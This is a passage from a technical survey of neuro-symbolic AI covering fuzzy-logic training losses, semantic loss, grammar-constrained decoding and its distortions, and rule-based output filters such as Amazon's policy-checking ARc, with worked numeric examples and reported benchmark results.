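Badreddine and colleagues also trained a logic tensor network to read handwritten digits from pairs of pictures, each pair labelled only with the sum of the two digits. The rule was that the pictures in every pair show some two digits that add up to the given sum. For a sum of 3, the possibilities are 0 + 3, 1 + 2, 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. An ordinary network, trained for comparison on the same pairs without the rule, chose directly among the 19 possible sums. A harder version used two-digit numbers, with 199 possible sums.

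| Task | Training examples | Ordinary network | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit sums | 30,000 | 95.95% | 98.04% |
| One-digit sums | 3,000 | 70.59% | 93.49% |
| Two-digit sums | 15,000 | 47.19% | 95.37% |
| Two-digit sums | 1,500 | 2.07% | 88.21% |

DeepProbLog, which uses probabilities in place of degrees of truth, scored within 1.5 points of the logic tensor network in every row.

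To measure accuracy, the researchers added up the digits that the trained classifier chose for each picture. Testing used no fuzzy logic, so the ability to read digits was in the weights, and the classifier learned it from the rule and the sums. But the comparison favors the system trained with the rule, because it was given arithmetic in both training and testing, while the ordinary network had to learn addition. Training also got stuck in about one run in five, so the figures for both systems average the best 10 of 15 runs.

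The exponent used for "there is" also had to be chosen carefully. Setting it to 2 from the start gave poor results. A high exponent favours whichever digits already look most likely, and in an untrained network those are random. Raising the exponent gradually from 1 to 6 worked better.

After training, users can query the system for the truth of any formula on new data. A query can show that the network breaks a rule, but it doesn't correct the output. A system can apply the rule again when choosing an answer by computing each candidate's degree of truth and picking the highest-scoring one, but the accuracies above were obtained without this step.

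A low truth value is more informative than a high one if the query only repeats the training rule. In another experiment, on 200 examples of crabs, the knowledge base included the rule that no crab is both blue and orange. As training went on, the query "if a crab is blue, it is not orange" became truer. With the product operations, the rule and the query have the same truth value for each crab, 1 minus the product of "blue" and "orange", and differ only in how strictly they average over the crabs. The result confirms that the network was learning the rule but does not test transfer.

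### Gradients that disappear or push one way

A network learns from a logical formula only through the formula's gradient. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) shows that several standard fuzzy logic operations have gradients unsuitable for training.

The Łukasiewicz "for every" adds up the truth values of $n$ examples and subtracts $n - 1$, stopping at zero. With ten photographs, the average truth must exceed 0.9 for the result to be above zero. If the traffic-light rule has truth 0.85 on all ten, the formula counts as completely false and no small change to the weights improves it, so the network learns nothing from it. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that only a fraction $1/n!$ of possible inputs gives a nonzero gradient, which for ten photographs is about one in 3.6 million.

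The Gödel "for every" takes the lowest value, so each step corrects only the worst example in the batch. That example may be a real exception, such as a raven painted red. The product version multiplies many numbers below 1, and the result soon becomes too small for a computer to represent. Taking logarithms solves this, because the product becomes a sum and each example's gradient no longer depends on the others. For the traffic-light rule, the negative of this sum is the semantic loss summed over the photographs.

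Rules of the form "if *a*, then *c*" pose a further problem because training can satisfy them by raising *c* or by lowering *a*. Suppose the rule is "all ravens are black" and a network classifies a white object as a raven. Since most things that are not black are not ravens, the better correction is usually to lower the score for "raven". But training with the Gödel implication, which equals 1 if *a* is no greater than *c* and equals *c* otherwise, can only raise the score for "black".

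For the traffic light, this means that two logically equivalent sentences train the network differently. Under the Gödel implication, "If red is on, green is off" has truth 0.4, and training on it lowers only the network's output for green. "If green is on, red is off" has truth 0.2, and training on it lowers only the output for red.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) measured the effect on handwritten digits. The network learned from labels for 1% of the digits and from rules applied to the rest, such as "if two pictures show the same digit and one is a zero, so is the other". Labels alone gave 95.0% accuracy. Adding the rules raised this to 96.9% with the product implication $1 - a + ac$ and to 97.0% with the Łukasiewicz implication, but lowered it to 90.6% with the Gödel implication. The Łukasiewicz and Gödel implications have the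 same gradient with respect to *c* and differ only in that the Gödel gradient with respect to *a* is always zero.

Comparing the pushes with the hidden labels showed why. Under the Gödel implication, only 7% of the total push on *c* was in the right direction. Under the product implication, 92% of the push was on *a*, and 99% of that was in the right direction, so the network was learning mainly what its pictures did not show.

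The best result, 97.3%, came from a product implication reshaped with a sigmoid curve. In their longer paper, van Krieken and colleagues report that the largest gains came from combinations of operations that no longer satisfy the usual laws of logic. So a rule can improve a network even when the training signal departs from the rule's logic, and a signal that preserves that logic can make the network worse.

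### Equivalent formulas with different penalties

Even without an implication, rewriting a formula in a logically equivalent form can change its degree of truth. "Exactly one lamp is on" can be written as "at least one lamp is on, and not both". With red at 0.8 and green at 0.6, product logic gives this formula a value of 0.92 × 0.52 ≈ 0.48. It can also be written as "red is on and green is off, or green is on and red is off", which gives 0.32 + 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.40. If the two values were probabilities and the lamps were independent, the probability that exactly one is on would be 0.44. The fuzzy results differ from this because each lamp appears twice in the formula, and the arithmetic treats the two appearances as unrelated.

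Switching to another version of fuzzy logic fixes one problem but leaves another. Gödel logic gives both wordings the same truth value, 0.4, while Łukasiewicz logic gives them 0.6 and 0.2. But Łukasiewicz logic correctly gives "red is on or red is off" a truth value of 1, while Gödel logic gives it 0.8 and product logic 0.84. Training with product logic can raise that 0.84 by making the network more certain about whether red is on, even though the sentence contains no information about traffic lights.

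Rules about whole collections have the same weakness. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three objects, two of which meet a condition. Those two have a property to degrees 0.7 and 0.8, so the rule "every object that meets the condition has the property" averages 0.75 over them. If the rule is written as "for every object, if it meets the condition, it has the property", the average rises to 0.83, because the third object counts as fully satisfying the rule. A network can therefore score well on a rule about ravens because most of its pictures contain no ravens.

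### DL2 and numerical rules

Many useful rules compare quantities, such as a rule that a speed must not exceed 50. DL2, a system that Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues published in 2019, turns these comparisons into penalties. A predicted speed of 57 gets a penalty of 7, and any speed up to 50 gets none. "And" adds penalties and "or" multiplies them, so satisfying either side of an "or" makes its total penalty zero. The penalties have no upper limit, unlike degrees of truth in fuzzy logic, which can't exceed 1.

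Engineers could write the traffic-light rule for DL2 as "red is at most 0.5 or green is at most 0.5". The penalties for red and green are 0.3 and 0.1, and their product is 0.03. The gradient is 0.1 for red and 0.3 for green, so training mainly lowers green. The product reaches zero as soon as green falls to 0.5, and a system that counts a lamp as on only above 0.5 then obeys the rule on that picture. Unlike semantic loss, DL2 does not require the network to become certain that a lamp is off.

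### Which networks absorb a rule

The design of the network matters as well as the loss. In *The Role of Transformer Architecture in the Logic-as-Loss Framework* (2025), Medina Grespan and Srikumar trained many small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with penalties from product logic. They varied the number of layers and the width, which is how many numbers represent each part of the input.

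In one task, a network had to recognise points that lie on a straight line. It had labels only for sets of three points, and formulas defined the other concepts, such as four points on a line. Performance rose sharply as the network's width increased from 4 to 16, then levelled off. Some of the smallest networks satisfied the formulas perfectly but became worse at the labelled task, which suggests that they satisfied the formulas trivially. Adding layers made this less common.

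A second experiment shows more directly that training can encode rules in a network's weights. The researchers trained networks on 4-by-4 Sudokus and on 5-by-5 Futoshikis, a similar puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between some cells. Training used only the digits printed in each puzzle and penalties for breaking its rules, not the solutions. The networks then had to fill in new puzzles in one pass, without any added component to enforce the rules.

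The best of 144 designs fully solved up to 75% of the new Futoshikis and 12% of the new Sudokus, and a typical design did worse. Labelled answers cannot explain this success, because the networks had learned only to copy the printed digits before the researchers added the rules. In that respect, the results are clearer evidence than the early ones with semantic loss, where the networks also trained on correct answers. However, the new puzzles were the same size and kind as the training puzzles.

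Larger networks were no better at this, and the widest did significantly worse on new puzzles. Their results on the training puzzles showed that they had overfitted, meaning they had fitted those puzzles too closely. Medina Grespan and Srikumar caution that they did not systematically vary other settings that affect overfitting, such as when to stop training. Their transformers were also tiny compared with current language models, so the widths that worked best are unlikely to apply to those models.

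### From a low penalty to a proof

A test set can only sample a network's behaviour. In formal verification, a program called a verifier tries to prove that a network has a property for every input in a chosen region. In the traffic light example, the region might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel. The verifier works on the trained weights, so a proof amounts to a removal test on every input in the region. The proof does not cover images outside the region.

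According to *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023), the biggest obstacle to verification is that most networks do not learn the desired property from their data. Engineers therefore add the property to the loss, a method that *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls property-driven training. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a cycle called continuous verification, in which engineers use the same formula as the training penalty and as the statement to prove.

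Adding the property to the loss does not ensure that the proof will succeed. Training checks a limited number of points in each region, and a single violation between them makes the property false. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls translating a specification into a loss the weakest form of property-based training. Some alternatives train on a calculated range of outputs that covers the whole region. They give stronger guarantees but usually handle fewer kinds of properties.

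Researchers also have not agreed on which logic to use for the loss. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) argues that existing logics differ so much that it is unclear which best suits this kind of training, and that experimental comparisons such as the one by Flinkow and colleagues cannot settle the question on principled grounds. Whichever logic engineers use, they still have to run the verifier on the finished network, and run it again if further training changes the weights.

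## Constrained decoding: masking forbidden tokens as text is generated

Penalties in the loss change a network's weights, but the trained network can still break the rule. Constrained decoding leaves the weights unchanged and, as a language model generates text, blocks every next token that would make it impossible to finish a valid text. Developers use it when another program has to read the output, since one missing bracket can make the whole text unusable.

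### From a grammar to a mask

A grammar is a set of rules for building valid texts from smaller parts. For example, the grammar of JSON, a common format for exchanging data, requires a closing brace for every opening one. Before generation starts, software compiles the grammar into a parser, which reads text from left to right and tracks its position in the grammar. The parser needs only a fixed number of states for a simple pattern such as a date, but nested braces require a pushdown automaton, which also keeps a record of the parts that are still open.

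The software then follows a recipe that Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, describe as standard:

1. The language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The parser marks each token that could still lead to a valid text.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
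4. It draws a token, adds it to the text, updates the parser and starts again.

If $p(v \mid s)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ after the text $s$, and $\alpha(s)$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens, the masked probability is

$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{p(v \mid s)}{\alpha(s)} \text{ if } v \text{ is permitted, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose a language model reports on the traffic light in two words, "on" or "off" for red, then "on" or "off" for green. As before, red is on with probability 0.8 and green is on, independently, with probability 0.6. The mask leaves the probabilities for the first word unchanged, because either word can still lead to a permitted reading. If the first word is "on", the mask removes "on" as the second word, and the probability of "off" rises from 0.4 to 1.

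Tokens complicate the second step because they rarely match the grammar's symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small formal language with operators named bvand, bvor and bvlshr. After a model writes "bv", the parser has not advanced because no operator is complete. A second component, the lexer, tracks which operators the partial word could still become.

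Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that two grammars describing the same set of texts always produce the same mask. In this respect masking resembles semantic loss more than fuzzy logic, where rewording a rule can change the penalty. The choice of grammar can still affect speed. For one pair of equivalent grammars, software that tracks every possible parse does a constant amount of work per token with the first grammar, but an amount that grows with the square of the text's length with the second.

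### What the mask guarantees

Masking guarantees that any text ending with the end-of-text marker obeys the grammar. Each chosen token leaves at least one valid way to continue, and the parser permits the marker only when the text is complete and valid.

However, a text may never reach the marker. A model can keep opening new braces, each of them allowed, until it hits a length limit. Dang, Song and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), where a model had to turn requests into function calls of at most 128 tokens. With ordinary masking and four candidate texts per request, 95.26% of the JSON outputs were valid. When the researchers also masked any token that left too little room to finish, all outputs were valid. Generation was 8% slower with the ordinary mask than with no mask, and 10% slower with the stricter one.

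The guarantee also depends on the parser being correct. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a type checker masked tokens while models wrote short programs. On one of the two benchmarks, the share of problems that one model, StarCoder2 7B, solved at the first attempt fell from 56.67% to 52.05%. Li and colleagues blame the checker, since a program that passes its tests should also pass the type check.

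Even a perfect parser checks only the form of the output. If the picture shows a green light, the reading "red on, green off" is wrong but still valid, so the mask allows it. Masking may nevertheless raise the number of usable answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) had a model with 1 billion parameters translate English into logical formulas. When the prompt only described the format, none of the model's answers were both valid and correct, compared with 19.7% with masking.

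Masking doesn't change the network's weights. But each token that the mask forces becomes part of the network's next input, so masking can affect later tokens that the grammar leaves open. Le (2026) isolated this effect in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models had to answer in JSON, with one field for their reasoning and one for the answer. Le changed the forced name of the reasoning field from "steps" to an instruction to solve the problem step by step, without changing the prompt. Accuracy rose from 81.27% to 89.08% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 60.50% to 48.45% for Llama-3.2-3B.

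### How masking changes the odds among valid texts

Masking also changes the relative probabilities of the permitted texts. Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes five bits at random, so each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32. The grammar permits 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. A filter that only removed the forbidden strings and rescaled the rest would give each of the 17 valid strings probability 1/17.

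With masking, 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. Both 0 and 1 are allowed as the first bit, so half of all outputs start with 0, and after that the mask forces four more zeros. The other 16 strings share the remaining half and get 1/32 each. The model gave 00000 no more probability than any other string, yet someone looking at the masked outputs would conclude that the model is strongly biased toward zeros.

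The traffic light example shows the same effect on a smaller scale. The model writes "on" for red with probability 0.8, and the mask then forces "off" for green. The reading with only red on therefore gets probability 0.8, whereas rescaling the probabilities of the three permitted readings gives it 0.62.

To get these correct values one token at a time, software has to consider how likely the model is to finish with a valid text after each choice. Write $h(s)$ for the probability that the model, continuing from the text $s$ without a mask, ends with a valid text. The exact conditional distribution is then

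$$p(v \mid s, \text{rule}) = p(v \mid s) \times \frac{h(sv)}{h(s)}.$$

Here $sv$ is the text with token $v$ added. At the start of the traffic-light report, $h$ is 0.52. After "on" it is 0.4, because green must then be off, and after "off" it is 1. The formula gives "on" the correct probability, 0.8 × 0.4/0.52 ≈ 0.62. Masking in effect treats the values of $h$ as equal for all permitted tokens, and Alpay and Senturk prove that it gives the exact next-token distribution only when they are equal. This condition fails in the five-bit example, where $h$ is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1.

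The parser cannot supply $h$ because it checks only which endings are valid, not how likely the model is to write them. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck note that exact conditioning is intractable even for the rule that a text must end with the word "dog". It would require adding up the probabilities of all texts with that ending, the same kind of sum that makes semantic loss hard to compute for language models.

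Rejection sampling is a simple exact method in which software lets the model write freely and discards texts until one is valid. This takes about two attempts on average for the traffic light, but with a complicated grammar the model may almost never produce a valid text.

### Correcting the distortion

Li and colleagues found a case where the distortion turns a nearly correct answer into a wrong one. A programmer wants to compute the rank of a matrix with a recent version of PyTorch, a machine learning library. The model's first choice, with a probability of 57.44%, is the function matrix_rank, which this version no longer has. Its second choice, at 19.21%, is linalg.matrix_rank, which is correct. The mask permits the token "matrix" because other valid functions start with it. Once the model has written "matrix_", the mask rules out "rank", and the model usually writes "power" instead. Masking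 therefore raises the probability of matrix_power, a function that does something else, from 0.20% to 57.70%.

AdapTrack, the method that Li and colleagues propose, can replace tokens it has already generated. When the parser rules out "rank", AdapTrack recalculates how likely "matrix" should have been, and the probability drops from 60.46% to 0.55%. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of about 0.9% and otherwise deletes it and picks another start. Over many runs, "matrix" appears at the corrected frequency.

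To expose the problem, the researchers tested the method on 419 functions whose names had become longer in a newer version of TensorFlow, another machine learning library. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave the correct new name in 5.97% of cases without a mask, 10.98% with one and 50.60% with backtracking. On 1,000 files of real code, the largest relative gain over masking was from 29.80% to 41.40%, and on general programming problems the gains were at most 8%. Backtracking adds no knowledge of TensorFlow to the weights. In about 40% of cases, the model already ranked the right name highest among the valid ones but did not produce it under ordinary masking.

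Other corrections estimate $h$ in advance. Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model of text, to imitate the language model. With this model, they can compute exactly how likely each token is to lead to a valid text. The estimate guides sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several candidate texts in parallel, weights each one to correct for how it was sampled, and regularly replaces low-weight candidates with copies of higher-weight ones. With enough candidates, the results approach the exact conditional distribution even if the estimate is poor.

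On function calls, the guided method reached 71.6% accuracy with 16 candidates, compared with 69.7% for ordinary masking with the same number. On database queries, it reached 69.1% with eight candidates, compared with 67.2%. The mask that checks the remaining length accounted for most of the gain on database queries, scoring 69.0% alone, without an estimate of $h$. With a single candidate, the guided method did worse than ordinary masking, at 56.2% against 59.8%. The hidden Markov model made generation 3 to 10 times slower than with no mask, depending on the model's size.

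Özgü and colleagues' system, SHIM, estimates $h$ with less computation. They let the language model write 1,000 texts without a mask and record which ones are valid. They then use these texts to train a small classifier that estimates $h$ from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. At each step, SHIM multiplies the masked probabilities by this estimate and rescales them. In the five-bit example, the right correction would lower the probability of starting with 0 from 1/2 to 1/17.

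The researchers tested SHIM with a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 grammars for formulas about bits. On average, the simplest version with all three inputs brought the output distribution more than four times closer to the exact one than masking did, though masking did better on two of the grammars. This version took 2.52 seconds per text, compared with 2.97 for masking, probably because better early choices avoid long forced endings. ASAp, an earlier method that learns from its dead ends as it generates, took 16.62 seconds and on average was further from the exact distribution than plain masking, at least within the 100 samples the researchers were able to draw. These results measure how closely SHIM reproduces the model's own distribution over valid texts, not whether its answers are correct.

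Reddy and colleagues change the model's input instead of the sampling. The model first writes a draft without a mask, then produces the formatted answer with the draft as part of its input. Once a draft contains the solution, the model assigns much higher probability to the required braces and field names, so the mask removes less probability. On GSM8K, this raised the share of answers that were both valid and correct from 15.24% to 39.04% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 86.43% to 95.15% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

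They also separated the effect of the mask from the effect of mentioning the format. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems.

| Model size | Plain prompt, no mask | Format in prompt, no mask | Format in prompt, mask | Free draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
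| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Enforcing the format lowered accuracy a great deal, while describing it had little effect. The draft recovered only part of the lost accuracy for the two larger models. Some of that recovery may come from having more room to reason, since *CRANE* (2025) argues that a grammar permitting only a final answer reduces a model's ability to reason, and that extra grammar rules can restore it. Either way, a wrong answer under a mask is weak evidence that the network could not have found the right one without the mask.

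### Legal moves and sound proof steps

A parser is a very simple world model that tracks only which brackets and fields are open. *Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025) replaces it with a program that tracks a richer world. For chess, the program stores the board position, lists the legal moves and permits only tokens that start or continue one of them. It updates the board after each move.

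Nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters played against Stockfish, a chess program, at five levels of difficulty. Each model played 20 games per level with the mask and 20 without, for a total of 900 games each way. Without the mask, the models attempted an illegal move in 897 games, after about five moves on average. With the mask, they attempted none, but they lost 898 games and drew two.

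The mask does not change the models' weights, so the unmasked games also show how the models play once it is removed. The mask enforced the rules of chess without adding any skill, though Ma and Hu note that the models would probably have played better if they had been free to reason before each move. Larger models also attempted illegal moves, at least in 2025. ChatGPT-5 did so on its 30th turn when Ma and Hu tried it in a casual game without a mask.

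Their second world consists of logical proofs. In a proof by resolution, each step combines two statements into a new one. For example, "B or C" follows from "A or B" and "not A or C". The program stores all statements proved so far, works out every statement that follows from two of them, and lets the model write only those. The task was to prove that three pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only two. None of the nine models managed this in 50 attempts without the mask, and all of them succeeded every time with it.

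The models may have contributed even less to this perfect score than to the chess results. Ma and Hu mention that the program can also forbid repeated and trivially true statements. Only finitely many different statements exist, so if repeats are forbidden, even random steps would eventually reach the contradiction. A comparison with random legal steps would show how much the models contributed.

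Enforcing rules about a modeled world also takes more computation than enforcing a grammar. With four pigeons and three holes, the number of possible next steps became unmanageable, so Ma and Hu had to stop the model from writing needlessly long statements. Qwen2.5-7B could then complete the proof, but its speed fell from 24.7 tokens per second on the shortest proof (126 statements) to 5.5 on the longest (627 statements).

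Ma and Hu describe constrained decoding as keeping all legal behavior "with the same relative probabilities". This is true of each single token but not of whole games and proofs, as the five-bit example shows.

### Semantic loss as the size of the filter's intervention

So far, training on a rule and filtering by it have looked like separate techniques, but a simple identity connects them. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$:

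$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as $q$ puts probability where $p$ puts little.

Let $p$ be the distribution of the bare network's outputs, and let $P(\text{rule})$ be the total probability it gives to permitted outputs. An exact filter removes the forbidden outputs and divides the probability of every permitted one by $P(\text{rule})$. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ is therefore $1/P(\text{rule})$ for every output that remains, and since the filtered probabilities add up to 1,

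$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \ln \frac{1}{P(\text{rule})} = -\ln P(\text{rule}).$$

The right-hand side is the semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the rule. In the traffic-light example, the exact filter multiplies the probability of each permitted reading by 1/0.52, or about 1.92. This moves the distribution by ln(1/0.52) ≈ 0.654, which equals the loss that training would try to reduce.

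No filter that always enforces the rule can move the distribution by less, a result that *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) proves for sets of strings. For this reason *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (2025) describes the exact filter as a projection, meaning the closest distribution that respects the rule. An equation in the work of Li and colleagues leads to a more general statement. If $r$ is the output distribution of any filter that enforces the rule, and $q$ is still that of the exact one,

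$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\ln P(\text{rule}) + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q).$$

The first term is the change the rule requires, and the second is the distortion a particular filter adds. The results for ordinary masking in the two examples are as follows.

| Example | Unavoidable change (semantic loss) | Added distortion | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 0.654 | 0.079 | 0.733 |
| Five-bit strings | 0.633 | 0.754 | 1.386 |

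Backtracking, guided sampling and SHIM can reduce only the added distortion, because the bare network and its input determine the unavoidable change. A free draft can also reduce the unavoidable change, but only by changing the input, so the benefit is lost when the draft is removed. Semantic loss reduces the unavoidable change by adjusting the network's weights. A network trained until it satisfies the traffic-light rule with probability 0.99 would need an intervention of only 0.01. With an exact filter, neither this network nor the original would violate the rule, but without the filter the trained network would violate it in 1% of sampled readings and the original in 48%.

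Engineers can estimate this difference without switching the mask off. Reddy and colleagues show that masking gives each valid text its original probability divided by the product of the $\alpha$ values at each step, so the average of this product over many masked outputs equals $P(\text{rule})$. For the traffic light, the product is 0.4 when red is on (80% of masked outputs) and 1 otherwise, so the average is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52. A system that records $\alpha$ at every step therefore collects the data for a removal test on the inputs it handles. For long texts, the estimate would need many samples, because a few rare outputs can dominate the average.

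The same number measures how much an exact filter helps. If every correct answer obeys the rule, filtering brings the model closer to the true distribution by exactly $-\ln P(\text{rule})$, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) proves for a rule about how models split text into tokens. Suppose only the green lamp is lit. The filter raises the probability of that reading from 0.12 to 0.23, which lowers the ordinary loss by 0.654, from 2.12 to 1.47 after rounding. But red alone is still the most likely reading after filtering, at 0.62.

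A small intervention by the filter does not prove that the network is accurate either, since a collapsed network that always reports green as off satisfies this rule without a filter. The identity shows only how much of the rule-following depends on the filter.

It also assumes that training computes the loss from the network's own probabilities, before any mask. A loss computed after the mask ignores the probability on forbidden tokens, and *Constraint-Aware Training* proves that minimizing it fits only the masked distribution. *GrammarRL* (2026) likewise enforces the grammar during reinforcement learning, so it never trains on rewards from invalid text.

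## Checking and repairing finished outputs

An output filter runs after the network has finished, so it can apply any rule that a program can check on a complete answer, such as a rule about arithmetic or a company's refund policy. It doesn't need to check at every step whether a valid ending is still possible, as a token mask does. Neither changes the network's weights.

### Reject, repair or send back

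The simplest filter rejects a forbidden output and generates another, as in rejection sampling. This does not help if the system applies a cut-off of 0.5 to the network's probabilities, because the same picture then produces the same forbidden output every time.

A repair filter changes the output until it obeys the rule, while keeping the total penalty for the changes as low as possible. Computer scientists treat this as a MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. The rule is a hard clause, which the solver must satisfy, and each part of the original output is a soft clause, which the solver may violate for a penalty. If the network gives a lamp probability $p$ of being on, a natural penalty for switching it off is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for red and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for green. The original reading, with both lamps on, has probability 0.48, and there are three possible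 repairs.

| Repaired reading | Lamps changed | Cost | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Green only | 1 | 1.39 | 0.12 |
| Both off | 2 | 1.79 | 0.08 |

Each probability equals $0.48 \times e^{-\text{cost}}$, so the repair with the lowest cost is also the most probable permitted reading. If every change had the same cost, the first two repairs would tie and the solver could pick either. MaxSAT is NP-hard in general, but it is easy to solve for a rule about a few outputs. Researchers have also repaired road-scene predictions and language models' stated beliefs.

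A repair can make an answer worse. If only the green lamp is lit, the original reading was right about green and wrong about red. The repaired reading is wrong about both, although it obeys the rule.

The third option is to send the output back to the network with an explanation of the error. A vision network has no input for a message such as "red and green cannot both be on", but a language model can take it as part of a new prompt.

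### What the explanation should contain

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) tested this kind of feedback on proofs about whether programs are equivalent. Without feedback, 56.4% of proofs were correct, compared with 79.7% with error messages from a proof checker, over 1,000 evaluations. The model Opus improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%. Part of the overall improvement may come from extra attempts, since the 56.4% is for models' first responses and the 79.7% is for their final proofs. Models were best at fixing proofs that reached the right conclusion through a faulty step, repairing 125 of 159.

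How much feedback helps a model repair its output depends on what the feedback contains. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true each time a program repeats a loop, and verifiers need such statements to prove programs correct. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) reports that telling a model only whether its invariant worked helps little, while pointing to the faulty step in its reasoning helps much more. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (2026), however, adding concrete counterexamples to the prompt did not improve results and often made them worse, particularly for smaller models. The system already gave the model a compact list of disproved statements, and the counterexamples mostly made the prompt longer.

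In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) check a model's written reasoning by translating each step into first-order logic and testing whether it follows from stated premises. When a step fails, the model receives the errors and revises its reasoning. On average, this raised the share of answers that were both verified and correct by 9.5 percentage points. Sending errors back to the model doesn't change its weights, but *VeriCoT* also uses the results of the check to fine-tune models, which does.

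### An ontology and a refund policy

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and how they can relate. Magaña Vsevolodovna and Monti (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Neuro-Symbolic Integration and Ontological Reasoning*, built a small one about engines and connected it to a program that detects contradictions. A classifier translates a sentence into logic, and if the result contradicts the ontology, the system writes an explanation for the language model. The test covered only four sentences, and the researchers simulated the model's corrected replies by hand, so it provides no evidence about how well real models respond to these explanations.

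One of the four sentences was that a battery causes an oil engine to fail. The checker flagged it because the ontology links batteries only to electric engines. But a flat battery can stop a diesel engine from starting. The checker applied the ontology correctly, but the ontology was too simple.

Amazon sells a much more developed filter, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which tests a chatbot's answers against a written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which experts can correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. If the translations agree, a solver looks for a situation that fits the policy and the premises but makes the claim false.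 If there is none, the filter marks the answer as valid.

In one example, a pensioner with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. A low-season ticket costs $37.50, which the 40% senior discount reduces to $22.50. A $10 processing fee and 10% tax bring the total to $35.75, which is more than the pensioner has. But visitors can also buy credit at 60 cents per dollar, which limits the discount to 25% and raises the price before tax to $38.125, including the processing fee. If the pensioner pays $15 of that with credit that cost $9, and the rest in cash, the total with tax is about $35.34, which is affordable. The solver finds this case and returns it as a counterexample. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, both 2025 models, wrongly approved the chatbot's answer.

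An and colleagues tested the filter on answers to questions about policy documents. They altered some answers to make them wrong, for example by removing a necessary condition. Each system made 1,689 decisions, 1,131 on valid answers and 558 on answers it was not supposed to approve.

| Filter | Valid answers approved | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations that must agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) |
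| ARc, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) |
| Three language models voting, all must agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) |
| One language model with extended reasoning | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) |

AWS's announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In this test the filter detected about 15% of correct responses. Its soundness, which An and colleagues define as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, exceeded 99%, but a filter that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure. Of the 179 answers that ARc approved, about one in 18 was wrong.

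These results come from automatically translated policies that nobody had corrected. For one airline's refund policy, several hours of expert correction raised the number of valid statements approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The researchers had used some of the test statements while correcting the policy, but about a third were new.

Rejecting so many good answers does less harm if the chatbot can revise them. For the park, it could say that $35.40 is enough only with credit. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of feedback raised the filter's approval rate from 9% to 46%. Feedback worked well when an answer left out a condition, but poorly when the three translations disagreed, because the error was then often in the translated policy. The chatbot's weights did not change, so its first answers to new customers would be no better than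 before.

Repeated revision can let bad answers through, because it favours any answer that passes the check, even by mistake. An and colleagues gave several filters up to ten rounds on the same questions, 14 of which could not be answered from the documents. With a single language model as the judge, approvals rose from 42.0% to 99.8%. The judge eventually approved answers to all 14 unanswerable questions, while ARc approved an answer to one. A lenient filter is therefore more dangerous when it sends answers back for revision than when it only rejects them.

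### Controlling which facts a model can add

Some filters check a proposed change to stored information before it takes effect. *LEANGUARD* (2026), for example, checks whether an agent's proposed tool use complies with a reviewed policy, given the agent's earlier actions and trusted information about its surroundings.

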